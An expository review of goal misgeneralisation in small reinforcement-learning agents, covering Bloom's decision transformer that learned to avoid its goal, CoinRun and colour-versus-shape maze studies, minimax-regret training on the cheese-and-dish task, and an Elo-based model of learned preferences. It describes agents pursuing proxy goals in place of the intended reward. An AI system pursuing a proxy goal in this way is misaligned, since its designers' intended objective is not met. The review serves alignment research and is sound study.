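If we count only the two codes for the square ahead, an obstacle's overlap with itself is 6 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 40, and its overlap with the goal is 6 × 8 + 2 × 1 = 50. An update that lowers the score for stepping into an obstacle by 1 therefore lowers the score for stepping into the goal by 1.25. It also lowers the score for a wall by 0.55 and for empty floor by 0.15. Learning to avoid obstacles therefore discourages the agent from entering the goal even more than from hitting obstacles.

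Examples of entering the goal should correct this, but they are rare in the data. A successful episode contains only one, its last step, whereas the agent may face an obstacle and turn away many times before that. Bloom removed the goal avoidance by training the network on the final steps of episodes more often than random sampling would. An example command for this task in the project's code documentation, also titled *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, sets the probability of sampling from the end to 0.1. Random sampling would pick the last step of a 100-step episode only 1% of the time.

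A calculation, again not Bloom's, shows why the proportion matters. It uses the same linear score, with both weights starting at zero and the same targets of −1 for an obstacle and 1 for the goal. Obstacles make up 95% of the examples and goals 5%, and each training step averages over them. At first, the obstacle's score falls quickly to about −0.9 and the goal's to about −1.1. Both scores then move towards their correct values several hundred times more slowly. An agent that stopped training early in this slow phase would avoid the goal more strongly than the obstacles.

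If half the examples are goals, however, both scores first rise to about 0.1 and then separate, and the goal's score never becomes negative. The encoding and the final answers are the same in both cases. The integer codes make the agent slow to distinguish the goal from an obstacle, and the mix of examples determines how it treats the goal in the meantime.

If each object and colour had its own input, and there were no other inputs, learning about obstacles would leave the goal's score unchanged. MiniGrid's own one-hot wrapper does not quite achieve this because its open-door channel is 1 for every object in this task. An update that lowers an obstacle's score would therefore lower the goal's score by a third as much. It would also lower the scores of walls and floor by the same amount as the goal's, so it would not make the agent avoid the goal in particular.

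Part of Bloom's final network still treats the goal as a stronger version of an obstacle. The network has two attention heads, components that determine which input to read (here, the target or the observation) and what to pass on from it. Bloom found that head 1 is responsible for avoiding obstacles. When anything other than empty floor lies ahead, this head reads less from the target, which encourages stepping forward when its value is positive, and more from the observation.

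For the square ahead, head 1's effect on the forward action has a weight of −0.864 on the object code and 0.168 on the colour code. Multiplying these weights by the codes and adding the results gives −4.85 for an obstacle and −6.74 for the goal, compared with −0.89 for a wall and −0.86 for floor. These figures leave out how strongly the head attends to the observation and what it reads from other squares. Still, head 1, which keeps the agent from hitting obstacles, discourages it even more from entering the goal. At high targets the final agent enters the goal anyway, so the rest of the network must outweigh head 1. Bloom links the goal-seeking to the direct path from the observation, where the goal square contributes 1.42.

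### What happened when Bloom removed parts of the network

To find out which parts produce which behaviour, Bloom ablated both heads and the MLP (the block of ordinary neurons that follows them) one at a time, replacing each one's output with its average. The table gives one example for each.

| Component removed | Situation | Probability of stepping forward before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | goal ahead, approached from above, target −1 | about 0 | 0.48 |
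| Head 1 | obstacle ahead, target 0.9 | about 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | goal ahead, approached from the left, target −1 | about 0 | 0.88 |

In these tests, the agent was meant to avoid the goal, with a target of −1. Head 0 matters when the agent approaches from above and the MLP when it approaches from the left, so the avoidance doesn't come from a single rule about goals. Bloom points out that the goal is always green and always in the corner, next to walls, so the network can recognise it in many ways besides its object code. An explanation of the accidental avoidance based only on the square ahead may therefore miss part of the cause.

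Bloom describes the whole analysis as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. In a later comment, he wrote that the neat division of behaviours between components had surprised him, and that he saw no strong reason to expect it in larger models.

### Did the integer codes cause the avoidance?

The arithmetic makes Bloom's explanation plausible, but he didn't test it by changing the encoding. He changed the training data instead, and the success of that fix shows that too few final steps in the data were part of the cause. The integer codes may have been another part, and Bloom expected that a one-hot version wouldn't have needed the fix.

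The avoidance has other possible explanations. In the saved episodes with returns of −1 and 0, the PPO agent never entered the goal, so the network learned to avoid the goal at low targets. If it hadn't yet learned to use the target enough, it could have avoided the goal at high targets too, whatever the encoding. The walls beside the goal could also have made the agent less likely to step forward. Over-sampling the final steps would help in both cases, because it adds examples of the agent entering the goal at a high target.

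A reader later asked Bloom whether the way he fed in the observation might cause strange effects. Bloom replied that he had replicated the results with "a less nasty encoding", and that they were mostly similar and a little easier to interpret. He gave no figures and didn't say whether the early goal avoidance had disappeared. If most of the behaviour persisted with a better encoding, the integer codes probably mattered less to the finished agent than they did early in training. This would fit the calculation above, in which both mixes of examples end at the same answer.

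He also blamed the encoding for the poor match between target and return at positive targets. His original post instead says that few saved episodes had low positive returns, and that randomly moving obstacles make it hard to reach the goal in an exact number of steps. He didn't test either explanation.

A direct test would train the same network on the same episodes with and without integer codes, and with and without over-sampling, from several random starts each. It would measure how often the agent steps forward when the goal is ahead and the target is high. Switching to one-hot encoding with MiniGrid's wrapper would also increase the input from 147 numbers to 980, so a difference in behaviour might come from the size of the input. Reassigning the integer codes would avoid this problem because it changes neither the number of inputs nor the information in them. If the goal's object code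 were 2 instead of 8, an update that lowered an obstacle's score by 1 would lower the goal's by only 0.35. If the avoidance then weakened, the codes would be the likely cause.

### What the PPO agent saw

The decision transformer learned from a PPO agent that solved the task. Bloom doesn't say whether the PPO agent received the same integer codes. It may have received one-hot observations instead, since the code documentation includes them as an option for PPO in an example for a different task with a key and a door. If it did receive the integers, they didn't prevent an agent trained on reward from learning to enter the goal, at least by the end of training.

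Integer codes are a normal input for PPO agents in MiniGrid. The Farama Foundation's tutorial *Training Minigrid Environments* converts the observation to decimal numbers and passes it directly to a convolutional network. The tutorial's environment is an empty room, with no obstacle whose code the network could confuse with the goal's.

An agent trained with PPO can also correct the mistake because it keeps collecting new episodes as it learns. Even a chance visit to the goal makes it more likely to enter again. The decision transformer learned by imitating a fixed set of episodes, and its own visits to the goal during testing didn't change its weights. An agent trained on reward could still get stuck if it always avoided the goal, but Bloom's study doesn't show this happening.

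### Comparisons of encodings in other tasks

Bloom's next study, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (May 2023), gave a decision transformer one-hot observations, but it also used a different task, which tests memory, and training episodes from a different kind of agent. The last two changes could account for any difference in behaviour between the two models, so this study doesn't settle the question either.

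Janssens's bachelor's thesis, *Crossy Road AI* (2023), compared two encodings of the same grid task. A PPO agent had to cross an endless series of roads, rivers and railway lines, seeing only the cells around it. Some agents received one number per cell, and others received two, with the second helping to distinguish different kinds of object. Agents with a small field of view did better with two numbers and got stuck behind obstacles less often. For agents with a large field of view, the extra inputs did more harm than good. Performance varied widely for all the agents, so small differences are hard to interpret.

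This supports the idea that representing objects separately helps, as long as the input doesn't grow too large. But Janssens compared one number per cell with two, rather than integer codes with one-hot lists, and measured progress through the game rather than whether agents avoided something they should have sought. The robot experiments by Scannell and colleagues did compare integers with one-hot lists, but their codes didn't stand for kinds of object. Neither study tests whether an agent comes to avoid a goal because the goal's code resembles an obstacle's.

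### Was the agent "shaped by reward"?

One reader commented that Bloom's finding was an important example of the idea that models "don't 'get reward', they are shaped by reward". On this view, reward is a signal that adjusts the agent's weights during training, and the agent doesn't necessarily want reward or even represent it. The adjustments strengthen some behaviours, and the encoding partly determines which ones. The commenter found it notable that this could happen in such a simple task, where an agent can presumably explore everything relevant. Bloom agreed, and wrote that he should have cited *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, an essay that argues for this view, and that the idea now felt more "visceral" to him.

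The case supports part of this view. Someone who knew only the reward would have predicted that the agent would approach the goal, but someone who also knew the codes and how rare final steps were could have predicted that a partly trained agent might avoid it. The commenter recalled weakly predicting the behaviour after reading about the encoding. This is weak evidence because the commenter reported the prediction after seeing the result, but anyone can repeat the reasoning with a few multiplications.

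This experiment is a poor test of the stronger claim that agents don't pursue reward, because reward never adjusted the decision transformer's weights. The transformer learned by imitation, predicting the actions of a PPO agent that had been trained with reward. Reward appeared only as a label on the transformer's training data and, at test time, as a target that the user typed in.

Even if an agent trained on reward had avoided the goal in the same way, its behaviour alone wouldn't show whether it pursued reward. An agent that does pursue reward will also avoid the goal if it wrongly expects a penalty there. An experimenter could test for this by giving the agent accurate information about the reward at the goal and seeing whether it then goes there. Bloom's network had no input for such information, since its only input about reward was the target. The early versions avoided the goal even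 when a high target required entering it. They may have had no drive towards reward, or they may just not have learned yet which actions lead to a high return.

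## When two goals earn the same reward, how does the encoding decide which one is pursued?

Bloom's agent avoided its goal early in training, and extra examples of entering the goal corrected this. More such examples can't help when two goals earn exactly the same reward throughout training. Maze experiments show that the encoding can then influence which goal the agent pursues, as can the mix of training levels and chance.

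### The coin and the yellow line

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train agents on pixels from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

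When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to pursue it in new levels.

The agent's policy and its value function also learned different proxy goals. The value function gave its highest estimates when the agent touched the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The policy and value function learned from the same observations, so the encoding alone can't determine which proxy goal a learner learns.

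In a second game, the goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, so the agent could not rely on position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. It seemed to have learned the goal's colour rather than its shape. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxy goals that use simpler features, or features that the network's inductive bias favours, but they didn't test why this agent followed colour.

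### Which colour channel did the agent use?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find out, and first noticed a problem with the original test. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the gem about a fifth of the time and the line about half the time, so the agent often had no red line to choose. The yellow gem was also a slightly different shade from the yellow line.

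They built a simpler version in which every maze was 5 × 5 with no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours, with the red, green and blue channels each fully on or fully off. Training one agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train and compare many agents.

They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and its sequence of training mazes. They then tested each agent in the same 1,000 new mazes. To check that an agent could still navigate, they counted the steps it took to reach either object. A trained agent averaged about 4 steps, compared with 96 for one moving at random. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching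 an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

As in the original result, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem. The gem was the same yellow as the training goal, so these agents seemed to prefer shape to colour.

One possible explanation is that yellow has no channel of its own in an RGB image and consists of full red and full green. On a black background, the blue channel is empty for these objects except where the blue line appears.

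| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing |

Suppose an agent has learned to find the yellow line using only the green channel. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it can detect only the gem, so it goes there and appears to pursue colour. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, it can detect both, but the green line looks exactly like the training goal in the green channel, so the agent goes to the line and appears to pursue shape. An agent that relies on the red channel would instead choose the red line over the gem and the gem over the green line.

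Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the apparent preference for colour over shape came mainly from which channel an agent happened to use. Shape still matters in their explanation, because something must make an agent choose a line over a gem when both appear in its channel.

The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread across the three channels, which could make the goal easier to detect in some channels than in others. To remove this difference, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for the red line against the gem and the green line against the gem became much more alike, as this explanation predicts. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

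If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran a linear regression on the two preferences across the 100 agents and found that one accounted for 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56). Sampling error can't explain much of the remaining 44%, because with 1,000 mazes per agent the standard error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Either other differences between the agents also matter, or the relationship isn't linear.

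One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel would have gone to the yellow gem rather than the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent had learned the line's shape and had a weaker preference for green.

Another result fits the explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the goal appeared only in the red channel. A yellow line looks identical in that channel, so the agents should have chosen it over a red gem. Instead they split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why. In other tests, agents trained on the red line seemed to avoid green and blue lines, possibly because they treated them as walls. If so, the green in the yellow line may have deterred some agents, but the study didn't test this.

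These experiments changed the colours of the objects and backgrounds but always used RGB images. They show that agents' choices follow the structure of the encoding, but not what the same agents would have done under a different one. They also don't show that colour usually matters more than shape, since *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape mattered more in its mazes.

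### Cheese on a dish

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, changed the encoding directly. In their Cheese on a Dish task, a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze containing cheese and a dish. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either object or after 128 steps. In most training mazes the cheese is on the dish, so heading for the dish earns the same reward as heading for the cheese. In the test mazes the two are usually apart, and an agent that reaches the dish first earns nothing.

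The observation is a grid of true-or-false values, with one channel for walls, one for the mouse, one for the cheese and six identical channels for the dish. The extra copies contain no new information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added them to encourage the agent to rely on the dish, so that any goal misgeneralisation would be easier to see.

They call a maze, or level, distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible intended return by more than a chosen amount C. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. This is the case when the cheese is on the dish. Mazes that separate the two are usually distinguishing, unless walls make the cheese unreachable, in which case no policy earns anything.

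The definition leads to a theorem about how rare these levels can be. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of distinguishing levels in training. Suppose training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. The theorem then states:

if p ≤ ε, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can be among the acceptable results.

The proxy-following policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. If distinguishing levels make up a share p of training, its average loss is therefore at most p. For example, if the cheese and the dish are apart in 1% of mazes, an agent that always goes to the dish loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.01 can't rule it out. If distinguishing levels make up a share q of levels at deployment, the same policy's average loss there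 is more than qC.

The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but not which of the acceptable policies training will find. The encoding can affect which one it finds.

To see how often ordinary training goes wrong, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with PPO on random levels and varied p from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% for comparison. They also used two other tasks. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, which is the proxy goal. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns rewards for opening chests, and opening each one uses up a key. Training levels mostly have few keys and many chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy, but the test levels have plenty of keys, so collecting them all wastes time.

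| Task | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed for intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | top left corner | about 10% |
| Keys and Chests | keys as well as chests | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish (six dish channels) | dish | about 1% |

Below these shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels, but on levels that distinguished the two goals they efficiently pursued the proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, but they didn't try any smaller share above zero.

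The number of channels can't explain the differences between tasks. The corner has no channel of its own, yet agents needed ten times as many distinguishing levels to stop pursuing it as they did to stop pursuing a dish with six channels. A destination that never moves may be easier to learn than an object that does.

Rarity can also have a lasting effect on what a network learns. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied linear networks in supervised learning, where the correct answers are given. They proved that these networks learn features shared by most of the training examples faster, and that those features can still have more influence after training has finished. For example, suppose two groups make up 95% and 5% of the data, their average inputs have length 1 and are at right angles, and the variance within each group is 1. Their formula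 then gives the larger group's feature a weight of 0.49 and the smaller group's 0.05. With almost no variance within groups, both weights would be close to 1. The analysis doesn't include rewards or actions, so it supports the general point about rare cases but doesn't predict a threshold for any maze.

### What happens when the dish has more channels?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish experiment with different numbers of dish channels. With one channel each for the dish and the cheese, ordinary training was fairly robust even when levels that distinguished the two goals were rare. Adding more dish channels made agents significantly more likely to pursue the dish. The reward, the mazes and the information in the observation stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that the encoding affects which of two equally rewarded goals an agent pursues.

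A linear model, which is not from the study, illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the agent predicts a square's value as a weighted sum of seven features, one for the cheese channel and six for the dish channels. Every weight starts at zero. In training, the cheese and dish are always together, so all seven features are 1 at the goal, where the correct value is also 1. Each update therefore changes all seven weights equally, until each reaches 1/7 and the prediction is correct.

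When the objects are separated, the cheese has a value of 1/7 and the dish has a value of 6/7. An agent that moves towards the higher value therefore goes to the dish, even though the reward was only ever for the cheese. With one channel each, both objects have a value of 1/2. In general, with D channels for the dish and one for the cheese, the dish's share of the value is D/(D + 1). This follows from the AᵀA result, because duplicating a feature increases its contribution to every update.

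The calculation can also include a few levels where the objects are apart. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and an occasional example shows either the cheese alone, with a correct value of 1, or the dish alone, with a correct value of 0. Each such example changes the objects' values slightly, and the many examples with both objects then bring their sum back to 1. With six dish channels, each single-object example lowers the dish's value by about 8.6% after this correction, so it takes seven before the cheese is worth more than the dish. With one dish channel, one is enough. If single-object examples make up 1% of the data, it takes about 700 examples in total for seven to appear, and at 0.1% it takes about 7,000.

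This agrees with the findings that agents with a single dish channel needed few distinguishing levels and that longer training helped agents with more channels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training on the dish task beyond their usual 200 million steps. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish. At lower shares, training for 1,500 million steps gave only limited improvement.

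The linear model gives the direction of the bias but greatly underestimates how much evidence is needed to correct it. With at most 128 steps per episode, 200 million steps contain at least 1.5 million episodes. When the objects were apart in 0.1% of episodes, the real agents saw at least 1,500 such episodes and still misgeneralised.

Work on supervised learning suggests one reason for the difference. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained networks to sort examples into two classes using two features that usually agreed. They made one feature more prominent by scaling it up, which has the same effect as repeating it. Networks with even one nonlinear hidden layer relied too much on the prominent feature, sometimes even when it predicted the class less reliably than the other feature. Deeper networks were more biased. In images, a standard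 vision network favoured whichever object covered more pixels.

Linear models showed relatively little of this bias. This is consistent with the 6/7 calculation because Hermann and colleagues' features sometimes disagreed, which gave a linear model enough information to find the right balance. When the cheese and dish always appear together, every split of the value between them fits the data equally well, so the encoding and starting weights determine which split the model learns. A nonlinear network can remain biased even when the data distinguish the two features.

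### Training on the levels where the agent falls short

If the problem is that levels distinguishing the two goals are rare, one solution is to find those levels and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this using regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets.

An agent that always goes to the dish has almost no regret when the cheese is on it. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent gets a reward of 0 when it could have got nearly 1, so its regret is nearly 1. In regret-based training, a second procedure, called the adversary, tries to choose levels with high regret. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps selecting mazes where the cheese is away from the dish.

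The ideal version of this method minimises the agent's average regret on the worst possible mix of levels. A second theorem shows that a policy within ε of this ideal is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of levels. This follows because some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A near-ideal policy therefore can't fall far short of the best return on rare levels, as it can when training maximises the average return. The theorem requires the agent to observe everything relevant about the level, and the guarantee can weaken when it doesn't.

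The experiments compared two practical methods. The first, prioritised level replay, draws random levels and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for repeated training. The second, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the levels it keeps. In the main experiments, ACCEL could copy a maze where the cheese and dish were apart and move its walls, but it could not separate a cheese and dish that were together.

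Both methods usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling did. In Cheese in the Corner, they produced the intended behaviour at a share of 1%, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, including 0.001%.

These methods also remained robust when Abdel Sadek and colleagues added dish channels. The adversary relies on the agent's returns, which show when the agent is missing the cheese no matter how many channels encode the dish. The number of channels made almost no difference to how often the adversary selected distinguishing levels. The encoding may still bias the agent towards the dish, but the agent gets much more experience that corrects the bias.

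The method fails if there are no levels that distinguish the two goals for the adversary to find. When the training distribution contained no such levels, the method succeeded only if ACCEL's edits could create them. When such levels were very rare, prioritised replay performed poorly because it can only repeat levels that have already appeared.

Regret-based training can also fail if the adversary's estimate of regret is wrong. Outside small mazes, the best possible return is usually unknown, so a practical version estimates it as the highest return the agent has achieved so far in that level. In Keys and Chests, chests were scarce, so an agent was unlikely to achieve a high return on a distinguishing level by chance. The estimate made these levels appear to have little room for improvement, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training on random levels.

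Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried choosing the levels where the agent earns least, which requires no estimate of the best return. For most training distributions, about 80% of the mazes chosen this way in Cheese in the Corner had no path to the cheese. Agents learned very little and did badly even on ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze has the lowest possible return but no regret, so an adversary that estimates regret accurately avoids it.

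All these methods assume that the reward is correct in levels that distinguish the two goals. If the designer never considered levels where the cheese is away from its dish, and the reward is wrong in them, selecting those levels more often would reinforce the mistake.

### How much depends on the random seed?

The colour experiments showed that agents with the same encoding and the same kind of training data can end up with opposite preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rarer differences by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, on a black background. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair.

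Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. Two others, trained on a white line, did not prefer it to a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, so these agents seem to have ignored blue. Another navigated worse than random when each line had only one colour channel. A search through so many results will turn up some chance results, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider one apparently circular set of preferences a likely statistical artefact. But a strong preference across 1,000 mazes is unlikely to be sampling error.

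The seed changed both the starting weights and the training mazes, so the study doesn't show which of these caused the differences. The encoding still limited the options, because an agent trained on a yellow line had no yellow channel and could rely on red, green or both. With a separate one-hot channel for each colour, red and yellow lines would have shared no colour input, and the choice between red and green would not have arisen.

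In the dish task, both goals were available however many channels the dish had, but extra channels made agents more likely to pursue the dish. When the cheese and dish were apart in at least 1% of training mazes, agents generally went for the cheese even though the dish had six channels. The encoding made the most difference when such mazes were rarer. If the objects had never been apart and had one channel each, neither the reward nor the number of channels would have favoured either object, so the choice would have depended more on the random seed.

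Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the dish results as averages over several seeds, which makes it harder to tell how the encoding and the seed combine. A middling average could mean that every agent sometimes went to the dish, or that some agents always did and others never did. The colour experiments included some agents with strong, opposite preferences and others with none. Separate results for each agent at each number of dish channels would show whether extra channels strengthen every agent's preference for the dish or increase the number of agents that have one.

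## Can an agent's preferences be predicted from the features it was trained on?

The experiments with gems, lines and dishes offered each agent only a few pairs of objects. Brown and Young (May 2026) tested every agent on 276 pairs, enough to give each object a preference score. These scores largely follow from the agent's training. Agents tend to seek objects that share a colour or shape with their training goals, and a model with only 57 parameters predicts most of their choices from a list of those goals.

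The mazes are 8 × 8 grids in which each cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent's input is a 128 × 128 RGB image of the whole maze, with 16 × 16 pixels per cell. The goal is an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. Brown and Young used PPO to train a convolutional network with 4.8 million weights.

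The training goals were crosses, pluses, diamonds or rings, coloured black, red or blue. Some agents trained on a single goal, while others trained on one goal and then another. In some runs the maze also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal. The tests added one colour, green, and two shapes, circles and hollow diamonds, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 objects and 276 possible pairs.

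Brown and Young drew their descriptive findings from 108 agents and fitted their predictive model to 298. They trained each agent with a single random seed, so one agent's result could be a fluke. They based their conclusions on averages over many combinations of goals.

### From choices to scores

Elo scores, which come from chess, turn these choices into a ranking. Each object gets a score V, and the probability of choosing object A over object B is:

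P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A test can also end without the agent reaching either object. Brown and Young treat this outcome as a third competitor, "no goal", and compare the three outcomes two at a time. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60% of runs, B in 20% and neither in 20%. Among the runs where it reaches an object, it reaches A 75% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points over B. A also leads "no goal" by 191 points, and B ties with "no goal". If "no goal" is fixed at zero, A scores 191 and B scores 0. The actual fit finds the 24 scores that best match all the tests at once.

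To check the scores, Brown and Young fitted them to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct about which object the agent preferred 89.73% of the time. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

This shows that the agents' choices are fairly coherent, because no set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, or one whose liking for an object depended heavily on the alternative. However, the scores describe averages over many mazes, so they can hide habits such as going to whichever object is nearer.

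### Do coherent choices reveal a goal?

A very simple mechanism could produce equally coherent choices. For example, an agent's network might respond to redness and to crossed lines, and the agent might move towards whichever object produces the strongest response. Elo scores would describe its choices well even if nothing in the network represented a goal. An object that is hard to detect would also score low, whatever the agent was trying to do.

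The agent's behaviour in training doesn't show what it prefers either. Reaching a red cross both earned the reward and stopped the step penalties, so an agent seeking red crosses would have behaved the same as one seeking to end the penalties. Langosco and colleagues compare this kind of ambiguity to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. The problem is that several reward functions can explain the same actions.

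Evidence from inside the network goes further than Elo scores, which measure only the outcome of an agent's choice between targets. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy*, researchers identified internal representations of the goal in a maze agent and altered them to steer the agent towards squares of their choice. This worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right corner. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a follow-up that began as an attempt to find out how an agent selects between targets in a game with several keys.

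### What agents carried over from training

Brown and Young scored each feature, such as "red", by averaging the Elo scores of the objects that have it. Shapes generally influenced the agents' choices more than colours did, and the cross was by far the strongest feature. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the weakest feature, and agents trained on black goals relied on shape instead.

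Training on one feature could also raise or lower the value of another, an effect Brown and Young call feature confusion. In their fitted model, training on diamonds raises the value of circles and lowers the value of rings. It has almost no effect on the value of hollow diamonds, which the model treats as similar to rings. The network may group these shapes by whether they are filled in rather than by their outline, though this interpretation is not Brown and Young's.

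Earlier preferences persisted through later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also valued crosses. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in agents never trained on them.

A shared feature could also block learning about a new one. When an agent trained on another red object was then trained on a red cross, its preference for red grew, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The order of the goals therefore mattered when they shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

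The training curves suggest why blocking happens. Average reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but in some cases it did not drop, because the agent had already generalised to a feature of the new goal. An agent that already walks to red objects reaches the red cross without attending to its shape, so few of its actions do better than expected and PPO has little to reinforce.

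### Avoidance or weaker seeking?

None of these effects is clear evidence of learned avoidance. Persistence means the agent continues to seek something, and blocking means it seeks the new feature less strongly than it otherwise would. Feature confusion can lower a score, but a lower score may only mean that the agent ignores the object.

A negative Elo score means that the agent reaches the object less often than it ends the episode with nothing. This can happen when the agent is merely indifferent to the object, so a negative score doesn't establish avoidance. Most objects had negative scores, and agents trained on more features pursued more objects, as one would expect if agents were indifferent by default.

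Showing that an agent avoids something requires knowing how often the agent would touch it by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this baseline at 20%. Some of their red-line agents touched green or blue lines less often than that, so they seemed to be avoiding those lines. The 20% figure does not apply to Brown and Young's mazes, which are larger and have a different layout.

Training with a distractor is the most likely source of real avoidance in Brown and Young's study, because choosing the distractor keeps the agent from the goal. Brown and Young model this by lowering the value of the distractor's features. But a low value could mean that the agent has learned to ignore the distractor rather than avoid it.

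### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences without running the maze. It replaces the network's millions of weights with a list w of ten numbers, the latent variables. An object's features form another list, φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The object's value is:

v = φ·Sw

The saliency matrix S determines how much each latent variable contributes to the value of each feature. An object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value.

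A preference function turns values into choices. With objects A and B in the maze, the probability of reaching A is:

P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of zero. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, where one unit of value equals about 174 Elo points.

The simulated agent trains by adjusting w to increase an objective:

J = P + τh(P), where h(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P)

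Here P is the probability of reaching the training goal. The entropy term h(P) is largest when P is one half, so it discourages certainty. J is highest when the goal's value is 1/τ, whereas without the entropy term the value would keep rising for as long as training continued. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the value settles near 1.43 and the simulated agent reaches the goal about 81% of the time.

Each latent variable starts at −0.372, a slight bias against pursuing anything. The method then takes 100 small steps that increase J. If there is a second stage, the method changes the goal and continues from the current w. The final w gives predictions for all 276 tests.

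An outer loop compares these predictions with the real agents' choices and adjusts S, τ and the starting value to improve the match. S has 55 adjustable entries, so the loop fits 57 numbers in total. All the agents share these numbers, so the predictions for two agents differ only because their training goals differ.

Training without a distractor has a simple geometric form. Every step moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, until the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The points w that give the goal exactly this value form a flat surface, and training moves w to the nearest point on it, which is a projection. A second stage projects w onto another surface. If each stage runs until it converges, the effect on another object φ′ is:

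change in v(φ′) = (1/τ − v(φ)) × (φ′·SSᵀφ) / (φ·SSᵀφ)

This closely resembles the overlap formula for linear models. The first factor is the error, and SSᵀ determines how far learning about one object spreads to another, as AᵀA did for rescaled features. Brown and Young inferred the matrix from behaviour instead of designing it, so it reflects the combined influence of the pixels, the network and the learning algorithm.

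### A red cross, then a red diamond

The fitted matrix SSᵀ contains these entries for three of the features:

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.52 | −0.41 | 0.35 |
| Cross | −0.41 | 8.88 | −0.79 |
| Diamond | 0.35 | −0.79 | 3.50 |

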